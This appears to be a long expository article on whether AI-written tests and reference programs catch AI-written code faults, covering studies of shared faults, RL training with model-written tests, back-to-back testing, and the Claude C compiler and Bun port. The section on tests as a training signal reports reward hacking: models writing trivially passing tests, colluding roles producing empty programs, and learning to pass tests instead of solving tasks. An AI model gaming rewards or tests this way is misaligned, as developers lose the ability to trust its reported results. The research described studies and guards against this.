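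Thomas was commenting on a different project. *Jas* (2026) describes five versions of an interactive application built from one shared specification, and uses differences between them to find bugs. It acknowledges that the versions are not independent, but they use different systems for display, layout and user input, so disagreements between them can still reveal faults. Using several versions to find bugs is easier to defend than using them to claim high reliability, because even one disagreement is useful.

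In the same discussion, Steve Tockey argued that AI models learn from code full of common mistakes and are likely to repeat them. He also thought that correctness had always depended on the specification. The circle fault fits the first argument better than the second, although nobody has traced it to particular training data. Jones (2026) replied that using different languages and different models, such as Chinese and American ones, would reduce the overlap.

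The contest results give little reason to choose models by country. Claude 3 Haiku, an American model, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a Chinese one, had one of the highest overlap scores, at 2.40. The lowest score, 0.80, belonged to GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both American. Two pairs are too few to settle the question, but in this study the models' strength seems to have mattered more than their origin.

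Voting can help on average and still call for caution, because a safety engineer has to rely on the particular versions in service. In 31% of the launch interceptor groups, voting removed none of the 419 shared failures. The engineer would get no warning from the vote, because versions that get the same yes-or-no condition wrong give the same answer.

All three studies used small, self-contained tasks. Nogueira and colleagues regard these as a best case for independence, because larger projects add unclear and changing requirements. But larger programs also leave more room for different designs, which might reduce the overlap in failures. None of these experiments measured which effect is stronger. The launch interceptor study also generated only one program per combination, so another run could produce different faults.

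The contest problems date from 2021 or earlier, and some models had probably seen solutions to them. That would not obviously cause shared failures, because a model that remembered a correct solution would pass. Many of the models in that study, including Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old, and none was among the largest available. They answered a prompt and, unlike agents, could not run and correct their programs. An agent might notice a crash or a slow program. It would be less likely to notice the wrong circle, since a program with that fault runs normally and gives the right output on more than 99.9% of inputs.

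## Do tests written by a model catch that model's own mistakes?

An agent that computes the wrong circle can find its mistake with a test, but only if the test uses three points for which the wrong and correct circles lead to different answers, and expects the correct answer. If the same model writes the test, it may repeat its geometry mistake when it works out the expected answer.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often models catch their own faults. It used five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) and three benchmarks of Python tasks, each with a description, a correct program and a set of tests. Every model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers kept programs that ran normally but gave at least one wrong result, and discarded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's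 tests. If several programs for a task remained, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests. This gave each model a set of its own faulty programs, without the most obvious faults.

### Before or after the code

Each model then wrote tests under two conditions. In the first, the session already contained the request for the program, with the faulty program as the model's reply, and the user then asked for tests. In the second, the model received only the task description in a new session. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program but passed on the correct one.

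Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. All five models did better with the description alone. The smallest gap was 8 percentage points, for Llama 3.3. The gap was about 14 points both for GPT-5-mini, which reasoned step by step before answering, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did not.

A fresh session does not help if the tester still sees the code. When the researchers gave a model the description and the faulty program in a new session, detection was 13 points lower than with the description alone. With only the program, it was 15 points lower. The difference between these two results was not statistically significant, so the description added very little once a model could see the code. People don't always react this way. The students who checked the launch interceptor programs wrote most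 of their effective checks after reading the code.

Even the fresh-session tests missed three faults in four. By the earlier calculation, passing them would reduce the odds of such a fault by only a quarter. The tests would catch a larger share of all a model's faults, because the researchers had removed the easiest ones. The 25% detection rate also doesn't show how much of the problem comes from using the same model twice, because some of these faults may be hard for any tester to find and the researchers didn't try another tester.

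### Attempts to close the gap

The researchers tried three techniques that might make a model rely less on the code it was shown: summarising the program before testing it, reasoning step by step about what to test, and writing tests and then answering questions meant to expose mistakes in them. With each technique, detection was still 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone. The study applied these techniques only when the model was shown the code, so it does not show whether they would improve tests written without it.

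More tests did not close the gap either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the self-verification questions and 4,374 from the descriptions alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Coverage cannot explain the difference, since it was above 95% for both the tests written after the code and those written from the description.

On one benchmark, tests written from weakened descriptions alone still had a fault detection rate 11 to 14 points higher than tests written from the original descriptions together with the faulty code. Other researchers had deliberately weakened each description to produce three versions, for example by making the wording vague.

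### Right input, wrong answer

A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program give a different result from a correct one. To detect the fault, the test must also expect the correct result. If a program omits the century rule and so treats 1900 as a leap year, any test on that year triggers the fault, but a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year doesn't detect it.

Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though their inputs often triggered the fewest. Those tests must therefore have had better expected results. Seeing the code may help a model choose inputs, but it may also make the model more likely to copy the expected results from the program.

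Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found a much wider gap between triggering and detection. They used the same five models and four benchmarks, and included programs written from deliberately defective descriptions. From 73,785 faulty programs, they selected 6,066 with faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered, then generated new tests for them. When the results are weighted by the number of faults in each benchmark, the new tests triggered about 53% of the faults but detected only about 4%. So for more than nine in ten of the triggered faults, the tests included a suitable input, but their expected answers were wrong or too loose to reveal the error.

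A difference in how the two studies repaired tests may explain why this detection rate is so much lower than 14%. Both used a test generator called LLM-Plain, which prompts the model to correct tests that don't work. Konstantinou and colleagues changed it to repair only tests that failed to compile, whereas Hamidi and colleagues used its default settings. A correct test fails on faulty code, so a tool that treats failing tests as broken may change the expected answer to match the code's wrong output. The harder faults and defective descriptions probably lowered detection too.

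Hamidi and colleagues also tried replacing the tests' expected answers. They took inputs known to trigger a fault, hid the code, and asked for the expected result based on the task description. Detection rose by 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. The test sets that improved triggered about 32% of the faults and now detected about 8.5%, so they caught only about a quarter of the faults they triggered, even with no faulty code to copy from.

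This result could come from a shared misunderstanding, or from tasks whose outputs are hard to work out without running a program. Wrong expected answers are also common when the code is correct. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (Alves, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), three older AI tools wrote tests from either correct programs or descriptions of them. Failed assertions, in which the program's result does not match what the test expects, made up 64% of all errors.

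### What coverage and mutation scores measure

Developers can't count the faults their tests miss, so they often judge tests by substitutes such as coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run. Mutation testing goes further by measuring whether the tests detect changes to the code. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". A test kills a mutant if it gives a different outcome on the mutant than on the original program. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

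Tests can get a high mutation score even when their expected answers are wrong. Suppose a leap-year function checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, and its tests expect 1900 to be a leap year and 2023 not to be. A mutant that reverses the function's answers fails both tests, and one that always answers "leap year" fails the test for 2023. The tests therefore get a perfect score on these mutants, but they also pass the faulty original and would fail a corrected version, because 1900 was not a leap year.

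In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined when the two measures are informative. They took 318 faulty methods (functions that belong to a class) from 17 open-source Java projects, along with the developers' corrected versions. Eleven models, two of which ran both with and without reasoning, wrote a total of 101,123 tests for the faulty and corrected versions. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty method and passed on the corrected one.

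When the models had seen the corrected method, those whose tests had higher branch coverage (the share of the code's yes-or-no decisions that the tests exercise in both directions) or higher mutation scores tended to detect more faults. Each measure had a correlation of 0.86 with detection, but across only 13 model settings. Among sets of tests from the same model, both correlations were weak, so the measures are better for choosing a model than for judging one model's tests for a particular program.

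When the models had seen the faulty method, coverage was only weakly related to fault detection, even in comparisons between models. Zhao and colleagues did not compute mutation scores in this case because mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the original program. Here the original program contains the fault, so any test that exposed it would fail and be discarded.

In one example, the method `StringUtils.equals` is meant to compare the contents of two pieces of text. Java can store text as different types, including `String` and `StringBuilder`, and the method should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" whichever type holds it. The faulty version calls `String.equals`, which returns true only if both values are `String`s. When shown the corrected version, a model wrote a test asserting that a `String` and a `StringBuilder` containing "abc" are equal. When shown the faulty version, the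 same model wrote a test with the same two values but asserted that they are unequal. Both tests trigger the fault, but only the first detects it, because the second asserts the faulty result.

People wrote the faults in this study, and the prompts included the code but no separate specification. The study therefore shows how faulty code misleads a tester, whoever wrote the code, but it doesn't measure whether a model's tests miss the mistakes that the same model makes when it writes code.

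Hamidi and colleagues found that coverage and mutation score were also poor guides for choosing among tests that a model had already written. Sets chosen to match the full collection's statement coverage triggered 33% of the faults, compared with 39% for branch coverage and 32% for mutation score, but all three kinds of set detected only 1% to 2%. Replacing the expected answers improved detection only in the sets chosen by mutation score. They explain that the inputs stayed the same in the other sets, but new expected answers should affect detection no matter how the inputs were chosen. The average improvement of 6.6 points is therefore somewhat uncertain.

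### Inputs that models seldom try

A wrong expected answer can explain a missed fault only if a test triggers that fault, and the tests in the study by Hamidi and colleagues did not trigger nearly half of the faults. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of input and behaviour that AI-written tests tend to leave out. They asked GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini-3.6-flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B to write tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four generation methods. This produced 14,320 test files, of which 10,329 ran successfully.

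The tests handled obvious alternatives well. If a function took a true-or-false value, they tried each value more than 93% of the time. They were much less likely to try unusual inputs:

| Input the function could receive | How often the tests tried it |
|---|---|
| True or false | over 93% |
| An empty text or list | 38.8% |
| Null (no value at all) | 34.8% |
| A negative number | 23.8% |

The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs. Branch coverage often fails to reveal such gaps. If a function treats missing text and empty text the same way, one test with empty text and one with ordinary text cover both branches, even though no test uses missing text.

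The tests also rarely checked what a program does when something goes wrong. Java programs handle errors in sections called catch blocks. Shi and colleagues emptied these blocks one at a time, and the tests detected only 10% of the changes. When the researchers replaced values inside a returned object with defaults, the tests detected only about a third of the changes, because they often checked only that the function had returned something.

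Developers can reduce this kind of blind spot by asking the model to plan its tests before writing them. GPT-5.4 tried null inputs 66% of the time when it planned first, compared with 33% when it wrote the tests directly. A plan helps a model include inputs that it can already handle correctly. It would help less if the model were working from a mistaken rule, because the expected answers in its tests would still be wrong.

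Shi and colleagues treated the original code as correct, so they counted a test as wrong if its expected answer differed from the code's output. This happened in 623 test files, or 4.4% of the total. The same assumption would be dangerous in ordinary development, where such a mismatch may be the only sign of a bug.

The functions came from public code, so this study cannot show whether models omit the same cases from their own programs and their tests. The concern is reasonable because AI-written programs in the contest results shared more failures on edge cases than on ordinary inputs. Human testers may miss those edge cases, since they also tend to concentrate on ordinary inputs.

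### Would another author's tests do better?

Konstantinou and colleagues did not test whether another model would have caught more of the faults. A direct experiment would collect faulty programs from two models and have each model write tests for both sets. If each model's tests caught a larger share of the faults in the other's programs than in its own, differences in skill or in the difficulty of the faults could not explain the result. None of the studies described here made this comparison for tests.

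The closest evidence comes from code review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two review sessions overlapped more in the problems they reported when both used the same model than when they used different models. This suggests that a second model might also write usefully different tests. The finding may not carry over, though, because a tester has to supply the correct output, while a reviewer can notice a suspicious line without knowing it.

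Comparisons of AI-written and human-written tests do not settle the question either. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reported that tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of 29 real Python faults, while human-written tests detected 5. But the model received a description of each fault and the code change that repaired it, whereas the human tests were general, written before anyone knew of the fault or without reference to it. The result shows that a model can turn a known repair into a useful test. Vathana and colleagues say that the model's advantage disappears without the fault descriptions and repairs.

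In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), human experts exposed 93.3% of the faults in a set of contest programs, while the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, exposed 43.8%. Qwen3-32B is well behind the models of late 2026. People wrote the faulty programs, so the gap is weak evidence of how well either group would find faults made by AI models.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that mistakes in AI-written programs clustered tightly, while human mistakes were more varied. Tests based mainly on AI-generated material concentrated on the kinds of failure common in AI-written programs and often missed human faults, such as logical errors and numbers too large for their variables.

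Similar mistakes by AI models could be easier to catch if the expected answers come from a trusted source. If many AI-written programs fail on the same inputs, a few well-chosen inputs with correct expected answers will expose them all. But when a model has to supply the expected answers itself, it may make the mistake that most of the programs contain, and those programs would then pass its tests.

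### When tests become a training signal

AI developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. For programming, the reward can depend on how many tests a program passes. People have written only a limited number of good tests, so some researchers have models write the tests as well. If a program and its tests contain the same mistake, training may make the model more likely to repeat that mistake.

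Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to do both jobs, using a method called CURE. They began by asking when AI-written tests can identify the better of two programs, if the program that passes more tests wins. Let *p* be the probability that a test has the right expected answer. Let *a* be the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and *b* the probability that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. Its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

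μ = *p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b*.

The first term comes from correct tests that the incorrect program fails, and the second from incorrect tests that it passes. With enough tests, the correct program is almost certain to win if μ is positive, and the incorrect program is almost certain to win if μ is negative.

Suppose 60% of the tests are right, and wrong programs pass half of those. If wrong programs pass only 10% of the wrong tests, μ is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.26. If they pass 90% of the wrong tests, because programs and tests contain the same mistake, μ falls to −0.06. Still only 60% of the tests are right, but adding more of them now favours the wrong program.

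Wang and colleagues expected wrong tests to favour wrong programs only rarely, because two separate errors seldom match. They noted that this expectation can fail when the task is ambiguous, the tests are inaccurate or the output is a yes or no. The leap-year function has a yes-or-no output, so any program without the century rule passes the wrong test for 1900. Earlier methods relied on similar assumptions. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) points out that CodeT, which ranks programs by their agreement with model-written tests, assumes that errors in the code and the tests are uncorrelated.

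CURE guards against shared mistakes by using trusted tests for every training task. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, so agreeing with the model's own tests doesn't increase its reward. A program counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests. A model-written test gains a point for each wrong program it rejects, if it accepts every program counted as correct. If it rejects any of those, it loses a point for each wrong program it accepts.

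For example, suppose four of 16 programs are correct, the other 12 lack the century rule, and the trusted tests include the year 1900. A new test that expects 1900 to be a leap year rejects the four correct programs and accepts the 12 wrong ones, so its reward is −12. A test with the right answer gets a reward of +12.

This protection depends on what the trusted tests cover. Suppose instead that they contain no century year, that 14 of the 16 programs lack the century rule, and that the other two answer "not a leap year" for every year. The 14 pass all the trusted tests and count as correct. A new test that wrongly lists 1900 as a leap year accepts all 14 and rejects the other two, so its reward is +2. The right test rejects the 14 and accepts the other two, so its reward is −2. Training would push the model's tests towards the same mistake as its programs. A single program with the century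 rule would keep the wrong test's reward from being positive, which is one reason to want varied programs in training.

CURE improved the coding accuracy of two models with 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.3%. Accuracy rose by 9.0% when a model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests for each task and submitted the program that passed the most tests. So the tests became more useful for choosing among a model's own programs. We can't tell from these gains whether the remaining mistakes were more or less likely to appear in both the code and its tests.

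Rewards can also encourage bad tests even when the model understands the task. If a model is rewarded whenever correct programs pass its test, it can learn to write trivial tests that every program passes. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) calls this permissiveness collapse. It proposes to reward a test according to how much its results reveal about which programs are correct, as judged by trusted tests. A test that rejects every correct program and accepts every wrong one is just as informative as a perfect test, so the method gives a reward only if better programs are more likely to pass.

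*V1* (2026) describes two problems in training a model both to write programs and to score them. The model could give every program a middling score to avoid large errors. It could also write empty programs that were easy to recognise as wrong, so that the two roles helped each other earn rewards without producing useful code. After the researchers adjusted the rewards to prevent both problems, training the model on both tasks produced better programs than training it only to write code.

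Training the code writer and the test writer as opponents removes the reward for agreement. *RM-RF* (2026) describes one such method, UTRL, which trains one model to write tests that catch faults in another model's code and trains the second to pass them. This rewards the tester for finding difficult inputs but does not give it the right answers, so a mistake that both models share stays hidden.

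Errors can also build up when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) warns that a model trained with unit tests can learn to pass the tests instead of solving the task, and that errors can carry over from one round of training to the next. The paper uses mathematical proof in place of tests.

Model-written tests can limit training when developers use them to choose programs for the training data. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* calls this limit a "verification ceiling". In its experiments, richer test sets raised the share of tasks that the trained models solved on the first attempt by about 3 percentage points on average, but just adding more tests had diminishing returns. A wrong test makes this filtering reject correct programs and keep faulty ones that share the test's mistake, so the next model may learn that mistake.

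## When the standard is a reference program, who checks the reference?

Model-written tests often use the right input but expect the wrong answer. A developer can take the expected answers from another program that does the same job instead of working them out. Engineers call this back-to-back testing. *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) describes a procedure in which a developer runs two or more programs on the same inputs and compares every pair of outputs. If any two differ, the developer checks every program for faults, even if only one disagrees with the rest.

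The comparison is automatic, so it can cover millions of inputs. Industry has long used it. According to Vouk and McAllister, the software company SAS ran parallel calculations when it moved its programs to different computers, and Intel used several versions of a program to help test a microprocessor.

### What agreement can hide

Rounding aside, a difference means that at least one program is wrong, but two programs can also agree on a wrong answer. Vouk and McAllister give a formula for how well comparison works when programs share a fault. Suppose a fault makes two programs fail together on one input in 200, and let γ be the share of those failures in which their wrong outputs are identical. One random input then reveals the fault with probability

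*P* = 0.005 × (1 − γ),

and the number of inputs needed for a 99% chance of seeing a difference is ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *P*):

| Shared failures with identical outputs (γ) | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| None | 919 |
| 90% | about 9,200 |
| 99% | about 92,000 |
| All | no number is enough |

A computer can often run 92,000 inputs quickly, so back-to-back testing can find a shared fault even when the wrong outputs nearly always match. It fails completely only when the wrong outputs always match, which happens if one program is a copy of the other, if both authors made exactly the same mistake, or if the output is a yes or no, as with the circle fault in the AI-written launch interceptor programs. Vouk and McAllister therefore advised developers of new software to follow back-to-back testing with other kinds of test.

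A developer who treats one program as the reference assumes that the other is wrong whenever the two disagree. If the mistake is in the reference, the developer may change a correct program until it reproduces that mistake.

### Faults in the gold program

The 1986 launch interceptor experiment used a reference program called the gold program. Knight and Leveson had it translated from FORTRAN into Pascal, and a group at the University of Virginia then reviewed the translation in detail. Two faults were still found in it later.

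The published results limit the harm these faults can have done. If the gold program alone had been wrong on an input, all 27 student versions would have appeared to fail on it. But at most eight versions disagreed with the gold program on any of the million inputs, and six never did. So if it was wrong on any of those inputs, at least 19 versions, including those six, gave the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson pointed out that undetected mistakes common to all the programs would only strengthen their conclusion that failures were correlated.

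An error that only the gold program had would have been easy to spot, because there were 27 other programs to compare it with. But a developer who compares one new program with one reference can't tell from a mismatch which of the two is wrong.

### When two correct programs disagree

Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order of a calculation can affect its last digits. In the standard 64-bit format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. If a program checks whether the total exceeds 0.6, the result is "yes" for the first order and "no" for the second, although the programmer made no mistake in either case.

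*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that when versions of a program compare the results of limited-precision calculations, nobody can guarantee that they will reach the same decision. For example, if the program opens a valve when a total exceeds 0.6, a tiny difference between two versions' totals can lead one to open the valve and the other to leave it shut. The textbook *Software Fault Tolerance Techniques and Implementation* treats the consistent comparison problem as a basic limit on using votes to detect errors.

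Ignoring small differences only moves the point at which two programs can disagree. If both round to three decimal places before comparing, 0.60049999 becomes 0.600 and 0.60050001 becomes 0.601. Differences like these had made the Research Triangle Institute's versions seem to fail, so Knight and Leveson gave every student the same limited-precision comparison function. This did not entirely solve the problem, since the same kind of function later made the Gemini programs disagree with the reference about angles.

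A developer who investigates every disagreement will spend some time on differences that are not caused by a fault in either program. The developer may be tempted to accept any two answers that are close enough, but this can hide real faults.

### How a tolerance hides a fault in a GPU kernel

GPU kernels are small programs that do an AI model's arithmetic on graphics processors. Engineers make them faster by splitting up calculations and changing the order of additions, so the output of a correct fast kernel seldom matches a slower reference's to the last digit. The usual test accepts the kernel if its output is within some tolerance of the reference's. KernelBench, a benchmark released in 2025, tests AI-written kernels this way. It runs them on random inputs and compares their outputs with those of references written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

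Suppose a kernel should average 1,000 numbers, but its loop stops early, so it adds only the first 999 before dividing by 1,000. The tester uses random numbers between 0 and 1 and accepts errors of up to 0.01. The missing number changes the average by at most 0.001, so the faulty kernel passes every test, however many the tester runs. But if the last number in real use is 5,000 and the others average 0.5, the correct answer is about 5.5 and the kernel returns about 0.5.

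A tighter tolerance would help here. With 32-bit numbers, rounding would change this average by less than 0.0001, so a correct kernel would pass with a tolerance of 0.0001. The faulty one would fail whenever the last number was above about 0.1, which happens nine times in ten.

The tolerance can't always be that tight, because many kernels use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. Between 256 and 512, a common 16-bit format can represent only multiples of 0.25. The running total in this example ends near 500, so if the kernel keeps it in that format, rounding will usually change the average by more than the missing number does. A tolerance wide enough for correct kernels then also accepts the faulty one.

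A better input can expose the fault without a change to the tolerance. If the first 999 numbers are 0 and the last is 1,000, the correct average is 1 and the faulty kernel returns 0. But to choose that input, the tester has to suspect that a kernel might mishandle the last number. Random inputs remove the need for that guess only if the generator sometimes produces values that make the error larger than the tolerance.

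Small differences can also change the text a language model later produces. A model may choose its next word by taking the one with the highest score. If the two best scores are nearly equal, two correct kernels can lead to different words, and the rest of the text may then differ completely. A test that compares the final text would report a failure where there is no fault, so testers have more reason to compare the scores and allow a tolerance.

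A reference program doesn't help if it computes the wrong thing. If the code being tested has a loop that stops early, a slow reference that calls a library's averaging function is unlikely to repeat that bug. But if a model misinterprets which numbers to average, it can write the same error into both programs.

### Random programs for testing compilers

If a compiler mistranslates a correct program without warning, the program can produce wrong results. Several groups have written C compilers, so testers can give each compiler the same program and compare the results. This is called differential testing.

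*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs to test compilers. Each program prints a checksum, a single number that summarises the final values of its variables. The testers compile each program with several compilers, run the results and compare the checksums. If one compiler's version prints a different number from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong.

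Each random program needs to have only one correct result. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of operation with no defined result, such as some cases of going beyond the end of an array, and 52 situations in which a compiler could choose between several behaviours. A program that depends on any of these may give different results under two correct compilers. Much of Csmith's code exists to avoid generating such programs, which removes one source of false alarms.

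Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, compiled a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports no case of two unrelated compilers producing the same wrong output, and contrasts this with the correlated errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The paper's explanation is that most compiler bugs occur while the compiler is working on its own internal form of the program, and these forms differ greatly between compilers.

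Their test method probably contributed too. A checksum has many possible wrong values, so compilers with unrelated faults are unlikely to print the same one. Two compilers could still have failed on the same program with different outputs, which would also count as a coincident failure. Csmith also tests few of the finer points of the C standard, where programmers might misread the same sentence. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that if all the compilers had been wrong in the same way, the comparison would have missed the error.

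Randomly generated programs also miss bugs. The generator Csmith eventually stopped finding many bugs in the GCC and LLVM compilers of the day, but other techniques then found large numbers of them. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explained that even when bugs remain, a generator stops finding them because the programs it tends to produce don't exercise some parts of the compiler. Their new generator, YARPGen, can predict the correct output of its own programs.

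### An AI-written compiler and older references

In February 2026, Anthropic published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes a compiler that 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote in Rust. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks. The compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Nobody supervised the agents continuously, so Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that guided them.

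The Linux kernel was a difficult test because it works only if the compiler handles every file correctly. All 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. The test system compiled a random selection of most of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the system compiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed down the faulty files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

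This procedure finds the cause of a visible failure. It does not compare every instruction with GCC's, so a mistake that did not stop the kernel from running could go undetected.

Outsiders soon found such mistakes. The compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. These results made Regehr (2026), whose research group built both tools, curious about how wrong the compiler was. He ran it on YARPGen's programs and shortened each failing program to a few lines. He then asked OpenAI's Codex to repair the compiler, with GCC and LLVM available as references.

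After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith exposed no further mistranslations. A remaining failure rate above about 1.5 in 100,000 is therefore unlikely for programs like these. A few faults had caused a failure rate of 14%, and repairing the ones that YARPGen found also removed all the failures that Csmith could trigger overnight.

Many of the faults involved the difference between signed numbers, which can be negative, and unsigned numbers, which cannot. For example, the compiler had a fast way to divide numbers that fit in the signed 32-bit range, which ends at 2,147,483,647. It wrongly treated many unsigned 32-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,294,967,295, as if they fit too. One of the shortened test programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. Regehr thought most of the 11 faults were the kind of mistake someone would make when writing a C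 compiler without reading the standard carefully.

The agents had used the existing test suites to decide what to fix, so a 99% pass rate on those suites was weak evidence of how well the compiler handled other kinds of programs. Its faults were easy to fix once inputs from a different source exposed them, although Regehr had thought the compiler might be so specialised to its original tests that it couldn't be repaired. He expected more faults in parts of C that neither generator covers.

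One repair went badly wrong because the shortened test program contained an operation that the C standard leaves undefined, so there was no correct output for GCC to produce. Regehr noticed and discarded the repair, but an automatic process that trusted the reference might have kept it.

### Does an older reference escape the model's mistakes?

GCC existed long before Claude, so a mistake Claude made while writing its compiler could not have spread to GCC. People had also compiled a vast range of programs with GCC, and testers had reported many of its bugs.

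Mistakes can still pass from an old reference to a new program. Regehr pointed out that Codex's training data includes many C compilers, and Claude probably learned from some of them too. According to Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*, LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, reviewed the code of Claude's compiler and thought it resembled a competent textbook implementation. Comparing a model's program with GCC will not reveal an error the model learned from GCC, but it can reveal the model's own misunderstanding of C, which GCC is unlikely to share. The signed-number faults were of this second kind, and comparison with older compilers exposed them.

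A reference the model has just written gives much less protection, because the same misunderstanding can affect both programs. Using a different model helps only partly, as the spread of the circle fault among the AI-written launch interceptor programs showed.

For most new software, no older program does the same job, so the developer has to write a reference or have one written. Comparing the programs does not replace checking whether the reference meets the specification.

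### What Bun's existing tests missed

A port moves a program to another language or computer, so there is always an older version to compare it with. Vouk and McAllister thought back-to-back testing suited ports especially well. The old version supplies the expected answers without extra work, and mistakes made during the port are unlikely to match faults in the old program. Errors shared by both versions also matter less, because the aim is to preserve the old program's behaviour, even where it was wrong.

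In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 to port Bun, a system for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which could run unchanged on both versions because it was written in TypeScript. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests that made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

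By July, users and developers knew of 19 things that had worked before the port and no longer did. All are now fixed. Sumner attributes most of them to code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, and explains four.

One bug involved an assertion, a line that checks that something is true while the program runs. The code inside Bun's assertion added a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page during development. In Zig, that code ran in every build. The Rust version used a form of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, along with any code inside it, so refreshing worked in debugging builds but sometimes broke in release builds.

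In another case, Bun read text that uses two bytes per unit. The old program ignored a stray byte at the end, but the new one crashed on it. A third mistake turned package names such as "oxfmt" into "oxfmtr" on the screen.

Nobody had written the tests with these mistakes in mind. A Zig programmer had no reason to check that the code inside an assertion still ran in a release build. The test suite was independent of the port, so it could not have inherited Claude's mistakes, but it left out the inputs and settings that would have exposed some of them. Running the old and new programs side by side on many generated inputs might have caught the stray byte, since the old program behaved correctly. Catching the assertion fault would have required comparing release builds in one particular situation.

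The fourth mistake also exposed an old error in the Zig program. Bun keeps long filenames in blocks of memory, and Claude had left a temporary block size of 64 where the Zig program used 2,048. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, which triggered an indexing error that Claude had copied from the Zig code. Comparing the two programs could reveal the lower limit but not the indexing error, because both programs had it. Before the port, hardly any project would have had enough filenames to trigger it.

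Following the old program too closely can also be a mistake. One of Bun's tests expected an error message when a configuration file contained 25,000 nested tables, because the old program would run out of stack memory. The Rust version used less stack memory and could read the file, so the test failed. The new release also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, and any comparison that triggered one of them would report a difference. Vouk and McAllister suggested that developers list the differences they expect before running the comparison, so that they can recognise any others as possible faults.

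### Variants that guard against compiler bugs

Developers can also use AI-written programs to protect a trusted program from a faulty compiler. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that uses GPT-4o to write variants of a short C function in C or Go. The finished program runs the original and the variants together, and stops if any two results differ.

The original function is the reference, so the variants must behave exactly like it. Galápagos discards a variant if it doesn't compile, fails the project's tests, or fails a final check in which another tool tries to prove it equivalent to the original. Of 600 variants of 30 real functions, 170 passed every step according to the paper's detailed results, but its introduction gives 234.

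The last step was important because passing the tests was poor evidence of equivalence. More than 450 variants passed the tests, but fewer than half of them passed the last step. Some failed only because the proof tool could not handle them, while others were wrong. In one case, the inputs 131,074 and 51,111,936 should have given 13,398,943,041,538, but the variant gave 7,235,012,610. The wrong output is exactly what results from keeping only the lowest 32 bits of a product that needs 43.

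Ron and colleagues then tried the method on three known bugs in Clang, another C compiler. In each case the compiler mistranslated the original function but none of the variants, so the results differed and the program stopped instead of continuing with a wrong answer. Compiler bugs often depend on exactly how a programmer writes the code, so rewriting it can avoid them. Three bugs are too few to show how often the method would work.

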